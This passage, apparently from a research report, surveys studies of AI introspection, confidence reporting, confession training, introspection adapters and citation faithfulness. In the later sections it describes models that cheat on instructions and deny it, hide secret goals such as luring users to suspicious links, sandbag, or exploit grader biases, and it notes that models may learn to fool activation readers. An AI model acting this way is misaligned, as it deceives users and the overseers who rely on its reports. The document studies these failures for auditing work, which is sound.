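People have less privileged access to their own minds than they think. In one experiment, people who had memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that when participants said which word pairs had influenced their answers, their reports closely matched the guesses of outside observers but did not match the real effects. The participants seemed to be applying the same general ideas about what influences people as a stranger would. A model's self-reports also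 need to be compared with an outsider's guesses, because even a correct report is not evidence of privileged access if an outsider would have given the same one.

### Guessing one's own temperature

Researchers have argued about models' reports of their own temperature, a setting in the software that picks each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it takes improbable ones more often. The model never receives the setting's value. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini, running at a low temperature, whether its temperature was high or low. It answered "relatively low" and pointed to the consistency of its recent responses. At a high temperature, its report was inaccurate.

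Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature affected the text, which affected the answer. Gemini's story about reading its elephant poem aloud does not qualify, because it most likely came from imitating human writers.

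Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. He can now say correctly that he has a fever, and the fever is part of why he says so, but he has only read a thermometer that anyone could read. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

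*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had already suggested a definition of introspection: a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

A model that infers its sampling temperature from its own sentence can satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition. It fails the other definitions if a second model can judge the temperature equally well from the same sentence. In principle, the first model could still have an advantage, because it computes a probability for every token and might detect that the sampling software had picked an unlikely one.

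Song and colleagues tested whether four newer models from OpenAI and Google had such an advantage. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models judged the same sentences as accurately as the writers did, and neither group beat chance, much as insiders and outsiders did equally poorly in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. Some models might still be able to sense their temperature, but this result leaves the original case as very weak evidence of privileged access.

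### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different task. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a prompt would be an even number. They also trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama's predictions of its own answers were more accurate than GPT-4o's by 17 percentage points. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself tended to change accordingly. The method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

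*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage may come from inherent differences between the two models, since GPT-4o might just be bad at imitating Llama. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its answer internally and then report a property of it. But in practice, anyone who can run Llama can give it the original prompt and look at the answer, which takes about as much computing and is more reliable than a prediction. By Song and colleagues' standard, Llama's self-prediction therefore adds little, although they cite the experiment as evidence of privileged access.

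Later tests have given conflicting results. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models tasks such as naming the fifth word of an answer before writing it. Without special training, the models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and a model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as one trained on its own. Van Duijn and colleagues call the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

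B may care more about A's character, such as whether A would hide an inconvenient log file, than about the fifth word of an answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-predictions of this kind on 12 models and model settings, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations, then how well various predictions correlated with those rates, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

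| Information given | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for a different model given the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

The one consistent effect of using the word "you" was that models gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. So if B asks A whether it would hide a log file, the answer will probably reflect general beliefs about AI agents, with a bias in A's favour. B would do better to show A's past behaviour to a different model and ask it for a prediction.

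These results conflict with Naphade's less than they seem to. A model may have some access to the next few words it will write, because it has already done part of the computation that produces them. How often it would lie across many situations is a different kind of fact, and perhaps no single activation represents it.

### A private signal that agreement hides

For the sale, the most useful thing M could know about itself is whether its answer is right. Instead of asking M, researchers can look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. If a probe on M's activations predicts M's mistakes better than a probe on another model's activations does, M's activations hold information that the other model's lack.

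In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They trained probes on each model's activations, recorded before it answered, to predict whether its answer would be right. They then trained probes to predict the same model's success from the activations of the other models reading the same question. Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

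This tie could be misleading, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The paired models in the study were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions.

Suppose M and another model, N, agree in this sense on 800 of 1,000 questions. A probe that predicts N's success perfectly will be right about M 800 times, though it contains no information specific to M. A probe on M's activations that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the models agree, will also be right 800 times. But on the 200 questions where the models differ, the probe on M is right 160 times, while the probe on N is always wrong about M.

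Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on the questions where the models differed. On factual questions, each model's own activations now gave a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. That is an improvement of about 0.02 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. In mathematics there was still no advantage.

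The factual advantage was absent in the early layers of the network and grew in the later ones, which is consistent with it coming from the model's success or failure at retrieving a memory. Whether a mathematics problem is too hard may depend more on the problem itself, which any model can read. In the sale, M might be slightly better than an outsider at judging whether it has correctly recalled the error code's meaning, but probably no better at judging its calculation of how slow the clock was.

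The effect is real but of little use to B, because on ordinary questions B could predict M's mistakes about as well from a similar model that B runs itself. Scoring only the disagreements makes the outside probe look worse than it is, because any signal about N's success is misleading about M on those questions. The study also measured what a trained probe can find in the activations, which doesn't show that M can state that information.

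### Injecting a concept

To find out whether a model can report an internal state, it helps to know what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by creating the state. The method is called concept injection:

1. Record a model's activations as it responds to "Tell me about dust", and subtract its average activations for other words. The remaining pattern stands for "dust".
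2. Tell the model that a researcher may insert thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the "dust" pattern to its activations in some trials and nothing in others.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

The order in step 4 matters because an injected pattern also makes the model more likely to write "dust". If the model had already written the word, it could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

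Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

This makes a positive report much more informative than a negative one. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate is probably below 3%. If a tester injects a concept half the time, a correct report should raise an observer's confidence that an injection occurred from 50% to at least 87%. Without such a report, confidence falls only to 44%.

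Lindsey also tested whether models use their internal states when nobody asks about them. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude said it was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" pattern into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude said it had meant the word. Claude's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text, though here the injected pattern made the account false.

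Lindsey stresses that Claude usually fails to detect injected thoughts. In one trial where the injected thought was "ocean", Claude denied detecting one and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made Claude incoherent. Even the successful reports contained details that nobody could check, such as claims that the thought felt intense.

### What the critics found

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, 75% of the time it said "apple". The models seem able to detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then fill in a plausible answer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to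 Nisbett and Wilson's picture of human introspection. Some of Qwen's yes answers clearly came from the style of the question, since at one setting it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often than that.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* criticizes two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers sort sentences into two groups based on a model's activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to sort new sentences. Success does not require access to the activations, since simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models. When the groups had nothing to do with meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the larger group. These experiments therefore provide no evidence of privileged access.

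That argument does not carry over to concept injection, where the visible text is the same with and without the injection. The criticism there concerns what the model detects. The researchers added trials with no injection, in which the prompt said that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. The two open models that had best reproduced Lindsey's result often reported these trials as injections. When given a choice between a changed prompt, changed activations and no change, the models could not reliably tell which had happened. This suggests that they detected something odd but not specifically that someone had altered their activations. Detecting something odd would still be a response to an internal state, however, and the experiment didn't include Claude.

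*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some evidence against a purely text-based explanation. Researchers gave three small open models a list of ten words, injected a concept at one word, and asked which word had been altered. The models chose correctly more often than the 10% expected from guessing. When the researchers put the concept's name in the list and injected nothing, the models rarely picked it.

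Even so, finding an altered position may be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine sentences, injected a pattern into one, and asked which one they had altered. They tested OLMo 3 32B at different stages of training, using copies its developers had published. In an early copy, a simple probe on the activations found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

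The injection leaves a trace that is very easy to read. A probe could locate the sentence 37% of the time even when the network's weights were still random, before any training. A model that passes this test may have learned only to read one obvious trace, so its success is no reason to trust its account of a long chain of reasoning. But Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out introspection. The early model may have failed because it was still bad at answering questions in general. The comparison was also uneven, since each probe had learned from 288 labelled trials and the model from none. And the finished model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected the pattern at a different layer, so a score under one condition, good or bad, is weak evidence about others.

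Models can fail to report much of the information in their activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance. In two of the models, a probe on the same activations detected the change with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model trained to make this kind of report answered almost perfectly, so the information was available and the untrained models didn't put it into their answers. One untrained model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence when its activations had changed, which someone who asked only for the answer would have missed.

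### Redundant or uncheckable

Suppose M can report some fact about its internal state. B then faces a dilemma:

1. If an outsider can learn the state as cheaply, B doesn't need M's report.
2. If no outsider can, B has no direct way to check the report.
3. So M's report is either redundant or uncheckable.

Song and colleagues defend the first premise. They argue that if a third party could reach the same conclusion by the same method, using the model's report is no different in practice from using an outside evaluator. Rubin's probe is a good example, because it is more accurate than the model and takes very little computing to run. But the probe needs the activations, which B doesn't have, so the report is redundant for the company that runs M, though not for B. The company could run the probe and send B the result, but B would then have to trust the company.

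The second premise leaves out checks that are possible but expensive. Suppose M can report one of its internal states for a cent, while an auditor must spend $100 on computing to determine that state from M's activations. Checking 10,000 reports would cost a million dollars, but checking 30 at random would cost $3,000 and would very likely find a false report if a tenth of them were false. This works only if M cannot tell which reports the auditor will check and the auditor's method is reliable. For most internal states, no reliable method exists yet, even an expensive one.

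B can also check A's claims against what happens later. Binder and colleagues checked each self-prediction by running the model on the prompt in a separate conversation, where it could not see what it had predicted. Otherwise, a model that had predicted its own refusal could make the prediction true by refusing. Repairing the payment server tests A's first two claims. If A's diagnoses turn out right more often when A says it is sure, its confidence is useful to B, whether it comes from M's activations or from a general sense of which failures are hard. B would need an outside observer's predictions to tell which, but can decide whether to buy without knowing.

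Many self-reports can't be checked against a later outcome. If A says it learned the meaning of the error code from the manual rather than in training, a successful repair doesn't show whether that is true, because A could have made the repair either way.

For such claims, a tester can create the internal state and check whether the model reports it, as in concept injection. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used a more natural kind of state. They gave a model random preferences on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as how much one of them cares about a washing machine's noise and price. The model had to learn these preferences from examples of choices, without ever seeing them written down. Early in training, it already chose well, but the preferences it described correlated only 0.25 with those it acted on. The correlation later rose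 to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a sign of accurate reporting inside the network. They estimated how much each part of the trained add-on contributed to the model's choices and to its descriptions of its preferences. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate descriptions, compared with 0.08 in 32 models that chose equally well but described their preferences badly. A tester could use this comparison to judge whether a report and the behaviour it describes share a cause, without already knowing the correct report. So far the method has worked only on averages, for one narrow kind of preference, and it needs full access to the network.

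B could ask an auditor to run such tests on M and publish how often M reports a state correctly and how often it reports one that isn't there. But injected patterns are unlike anything in normal use, as Lindsey points out, so these rates could be quite different for states that arise while M reads log files. The tests also give the model no reason to lie, so a model that named every injected concept correctly could still deny, during the sale, that it had seen B's price.

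## Whether the report matches the internal state

A model can hold accurate information about itself and still report something different. A self-report is faithful if it matches the model's internal state and that state caused it.

When A claims to be 90% sure of a diagnosis, three numbers are involved: the signal in model M's activations for how likely the diagnosis is to be right, the figure A writes, and the share of such diagnoses that turn out to be right. Any two of these can differ. If the signal is 60% and A writes 60%, but only 40% of such diagnoses are right, A has reported the signal faithfully but the signal is inaccurate. If the signal is 60%, A writes 90%, and 90% of such diagnoses are right, the report is calibrated but unfaithful to the signal.

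B could safely rely on the calibrated figure, whatever M's activations contain. Faithfulness matters more for claims that no later outcome can test, such as A's denial that it has seen B's price. It also matters in unfamiliar cases, where A's record is a poor guide.

### How sure a sentence sounds

A often expresses confidence through its tone instead of a number. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measure whether the tone fits. They rate each sentence from 0 to 1 for decisiveness, which is how sure it sounds to a reader, and estimate the model's own confidence in it on the same scale. The score is:

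faithful calibration = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose A writes, "The server's clock is slow. That is probably why the payments failed." The sentences have a decisiveness of 1.0 and 0.7, while M's confidence in them is 0.9 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, so the average gap is 0.2 and the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

A score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. If A wrote every sentence with a decisiveness of 0.7 while its confidence varied evenly between 0.4 and 1, the average gap would be 0.15 and A would score 0.85, but B could not tell from A's tone which sentences to doubt.

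Gani and colleagues tested seven models, most of them reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Two that they tested on all five sets of questions had average scores between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on how the researchers estimated confidence. Training a model to reason made the match worse. A small Llama model learned to write with more hesitation and self-correction, and its decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its estimated confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The score for the match fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Asking models for more faithful wording made almost no difference, even when the researchers told them they had good access to their own confidence.

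These results depend on how the model's confidence is estimated. One estimate used token probabilities, and its correlation with decisiveness was 0.63. Another restarted the model from the same point ten times and counted how often it continued in a consistent way, and its correlation was only 0.10. A developer who reports that a model's tone is faithful should therefore state which estimate they used.

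A model might still use hedging words in its own consistent way. If A's "perhaps" always meant 80% confidence, B could learn to read it that way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict its confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average when the phrase's average came from the same set of questions, and by 0.26 when it came from a different set.

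Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation for one Qwen model fell from 0.88 to 0.27. B can therefore treat a hedge from A as a mild warning, but shouldn't read much into the choice between "probably" and "I think".

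### How a model produces its figure

If B asks for a number, M might generate one then from the question and answer, or it might already have evaluated the answer and stored the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two explanations, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and a request for the model's confidence, which ended in a colon. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

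The researchers changed the activations at particular points and watched the stated confidence:

1. They added a pattern for high or low confidence at the line break. The stated confidence rose or fell accordingly, whereas the same change one token later had no effect.
2. They copied the line-break activations from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same.
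3. They stopped the final colon from drawing on the question and answer directly. This had no more effect than a control. When they stopped it from drawing on the line break instead, up to 21% of the figures changed, compared with about 10% for the control.

The model seems to evaluate its answer as it writes it, store the result just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked how confident it is. The stored result also contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The effects were partial, and Kumaran and colleagues think other routes may also contribute. They found a similar pattern in a small Qwen model and in a reasoning model.

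This is good evidence that an internal state helps cause the figure. A faithful report must also match the model's best information about whether its answer is right, and the figure may not. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined this second requirement in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They had each model attempt every question 50 times, then trained a probe to predict its success rate on each question from the activations at the end of the prompt. In a Qwen model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the real success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

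Each of these probes multiplies the activations by a list of weights and adds up the results, so the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the model seems to represent its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state.

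Miao and Ungar compared the direction from low to high stated confidence with the direction from low to high accuracy. The similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same response. B might therefore get a better figure by asking for it in a separate call, though nobody has shown this for models as large as those now sold.

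The two studies are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues show that the figure comes from a real evaluation, and Miao and Ungar show that this evaluation can leave out much of what the activations reveal about accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares how well confidence predicts a correct answer with how well it predicts whether the model will later decline to answer. Its results suggest that a figure of 90% may mean mainly that M will stick with its answer.

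### Training the figure

Developers can try to train a model to state its confidence more accurately by rewarding calibration. However, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that their figures were concentrated on a few high values even when their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces, so a model that almost never writes "30%" is almost never rewarded for it, even when "30%" would have earned a better score.

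After such training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. To correct this, Wang and colleagues propose training the model first on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale. This improved calibration with all five reward methods they tried.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found the same problem in a small Gemma model. The model reported close to full confidence in nearly every answer. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe on its activations reached 0.837. Cacioli trained the model to state how often it got a question right in ten attempts. The first training set left out questions the model usually got wrong, so it contained hardly any examples of low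 confidence, and the score fell to 0.509.

With those questions included, the score rose to 0.774. But the model's accuracy on trivia dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the figure it gave was almost always either 5% or 95%. The result also doesn't show that the figure now comes from the signal the probe detected, since the model may instead have learned what hard questions look like.

### Confessions

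Confidence is only one of the things B wants A to be honest about. OpenAI has tried to train a model to admit when it broke an instruction or took a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which works as follows:

1. The model answers a request and earns a reward for the quality of the answer, as in ordinary training.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
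3. A second model, the judge, scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps both rewards.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all answers, which makes it hard to use as a soundness error. If the model broke an instruction in 20% of the tests, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

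The main objection is that a judge can reward honesty only when it recognizes it. Suppose A skips a check so subtly that the judge would accept a denial 99% of the time. The judge might misunderstand an honest admission and accept it only 90% of the time. Training would then reward the denial more often than the admission.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) reply in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty can be the better strategy even when the judge can be fooled. If the judge accepts a false denial half the time, a model that cheated still does better by admitting it, as long as the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time. They expect this to be common, because the model can point to evidence that it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

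OpenAI tested this idea with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which often led the judge to accept the answer. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the rate at which the model admitted the fault rose to nearly 100%.

The experiment supports the reply for faults that are obvious once someone points them out. It doesn't answer the objection for faults that the judge would rarely suspect and might not understand, the kind B has most reason to fear from a capable seller. Barak and colleagues also concede that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but not to what they didn't know to ask about.

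According to OpenAI, most of the model's missed confessions came from confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about a model with a reason to hide something. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested GPT-4.1 in that situation by giving it a secret goal, such as getting a user to open a suspicious link, and telling it not to reveal the goal. When questioned, the ordinary model always denied having a secret goal.

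They then trained a copy on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, wrongly half the time, and told the truth when asked whether the answer was correct. This copy admitted nearly all its secret goals, and when it had none, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. That is a surprisingly large effect from training on simple factual errors. But the model could read its secret goals in its context, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would admit a goal it had acquired only through training.

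A confession also has to reach B. A's operator could use a model without this training, or withhold the confession. Confessions are therefore more useful to the operator than to B, unless B or an auditor can request them directly.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues build their introspection adapter, the add-on that makes a model describe behavior it learned in training, in four steps:

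1. Make hundreds of copies of one model and train each to have a known peculiarity, such as playing down fire risks.
2. Train a single add-on on all the copies together, so that each copy describes its own peculiarity when the add-on is attached.
3. Train the add-on further to prefer accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.
4. Attach it to a new model that someone else has made from the same original, and ask about that model's behavior.

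They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors and not to confess them. An AI investigator used one tool at a time and made ten guesses about each model. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. This measure is generous, because an investigator that succeeds may still have made nine wrong guesses.

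False reports are the method's main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original model, it often described peculiarities that only the training copies had. They also applied an adapter to the two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute's contest, and 33.0% of the responses reported something like sandbagging. So did 15.8% of responses from models that were not sandbagging. One such report should raise an auditor's confidence that a model is sandbagging from 50% to only about 68%.

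The adapter can also miss the reason behind a behavior. One test model had learned 52 ways to exploit the biases of an automatic grader. It admitted 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. But it never disclosed the most important fact, that all 52 served a hidden goal of getting high scores from the grader.

An adapter works only on models made from the same original, and attaching it requires access to the weights. B doesn't have that access, so A's side or an auditor would have to run the test.

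### Reading the activations directly

An owner could also show B a reading of the model's activations instead of its statements, such as a probe's estimate of whether an answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with a forecasting model's stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

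On familiar questions, B could get much of this benefit without a probe. The stated figures ranked the forecasts about as well as the probe did, so B could correct them using the model's record. On questions from one unfamiliar news source, though, the stated figures barely separated right forecasts from wrong ones, which this kind of correction can't fix. The probe stayed better calibrated there, so a probe reading may be most useful on unfamiliar questions, where A's record is the least relevant.

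A probe can also pick up information that the model does not use. At several points in the text, Kumaran and colleagues could predict from the activations whether an answer was correct, but changing the activations there had no effect on the stated confidence. This doesn't matter if B only wants to predict whether the diagnosis is right. But if a probe gives 60% and A reports 90%, B can't conclude that A lied, because A may not have used the information the probe found when it produced its figure.

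Other tools use a second language model to answer questions about M's activations in ordinary language, so an auditor could ask whether M was considering B's price limit without first training a probe for that question. The answer is easier to understand than a probe's output but harder to trust, since the second model can write a plausible guess. One check is to ask the same question about activations from an unrelated conversation. If the answer stays the same, it is not evidence about M.

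When A's owner runs the reader, B has to trust the owner on several points:

- The activations came from the model that made the offer, while it was making it.
- The reader is the one whose error rates the owner quotes, and someone measured those rates on similar cases with known answers.
- The owner did not try several readers and show B only the most favorable result.

The counterparty could take less on trust if the owner committed to one reader before the sale and let an auditor mix in test cases with known answers. It could take even less on trust if an auditor ran the reader independently, but the owner would have to give the auditor access to the model. Training can also make these readings less reliable, because a model may learn to produce activations that lead to false readings.

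## Showing which sources an answer rests on

A's claim 3 is that it got its diagnosis from log file 7 and the vendor's manual. "Got it from" can mean at least three things. For the manual, which defines the error code in log file 7 as a rejected time stamp, they are:

- **Support:** the manual says what A says about the code.
- **Cause:** the manual was in model M's context, and its text led M to write that explanation.
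- **Learning origin:** M learned the code's meaning in training from a particular text, such as a public copy of the manual.

Suppose M learned the code's meaning in training. It writes the explanation from memory, then cites the manual because the manual contains matching words. The citation is correct, so the claim of support is true, but the claim of cause is false because M would have written the same thing without the manual. The claim of learning origin could be true if M's training data included the manual, but M may equally have learned the code from a forum post. B sees the same citation whether or not the manual shaped the explanation, and wherever M learned the code.

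A model may cite a document that supports its statement but did not influence it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization, and counts a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

B can often ignore the difference, since a manual that supports the explanation is good evidence for it whatever happened inside M. What caused the explanation matters more when B can't easily judge the document, or when the document turns out to be wrong. For example, if the vendor withdraws the manual, B will want to know whether A's explanation depended on it.

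### Citations that follow matching words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

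Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added four words of its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

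The planted words moved 9 to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. When the researchers planted words in documents that the answer already cited for something else, and counted any citation of those documents, the rate was 79 to 90%. In the control, without the planted words, it was 100%, so the high rate was not evidence of post-rationalization.

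Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. They concede that a model that cites the altered document may just be following the instruction to answer from the documents, since the altered document does contain the words.

Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied activations between the two runs to find which parts of the network determine whether it adds a citation. Citing depended heavily on matching a name in the question with the same name in the document, and the activations at the answer itself were not among the most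 important. When they strengthened the responsible parts by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had been missing, and its answers hardly changed. This suggests that, in this model, citing a source is at least partly separate from producing the answer.

### Deleting sources to find the cause

A tester can look for the cause directly by removing documents and checking whether the answer becomes less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

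1. Split the context into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Delete each source with a probability of one half, and calculate how likely the model is to give its original answer from what remains.
3. Repeat this with different random deletions, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), from which sources are present. The weight of each source is its score.

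The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs needed growing only slowly with the length of the context. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Suppose the context contains log files 7 and 12, and the tester wants to know which one led M to write "The vendor rejected the time stamps." For simplicity, this example uses natural log-probabilities instead of log-odds.

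| Files in the context | Log-probability of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.5 | 61% |
| Only file 7 | −0.6 | 55% |
| Only file 12 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| Neither | −4.6 | 1.0% |

Removing file 7 lowers the log-probability by 4.0, which makes the answer about 55 times less likely. Removing file 12 lowers it by 0.1, which makes the answer about 10% less likely. A linear model fits these numbers exactly if it starts at −4.6 and adds 4.0 when file 7 is present and 0.1 when file 12 is. With the penalty, file 12's score would probably be zero.

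The method works well when one source has a strong effect of its own. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a context, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But the method can miss indirect causes. If A writes "The clock was slow. That is why the payments failed", the test may find no source for the second sentence, because it leaves the first sentence in place and the second follows from it.

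Later methods avoid some of the computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) estimates the scores from a model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) compares the model's output probabilities with and without parts of the context, so it doesn't need to fit a linear model.

### When two sources say the same thing

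Suppose both log files contain the error code. The log-probability is −0.5 if either file is present and falls to −4.5 only if both are missing. Deleting either file alone has no effect, so a tester who tried only single deletions would conclude that neither file mattered. A linear model fitted to all four combinations gives each file a score of 2.0. It therefore predicts that deleting file 7 alone would lower the log-probability by 2.0, but the actual change would be zero.

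More copies make this worse. If ten files contain the code, a random deletion removes all ten only about once in 1,024 runs, so the chance that any of 32 runs changes the answer is about 3%. ContextCite would then probably give every file a score near zero, even though the answer depends entirely on the files. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few deletions out of the fit and checking whether the linear model predicts their results. This check would reveal the failure with two copies, but usually not with ten.

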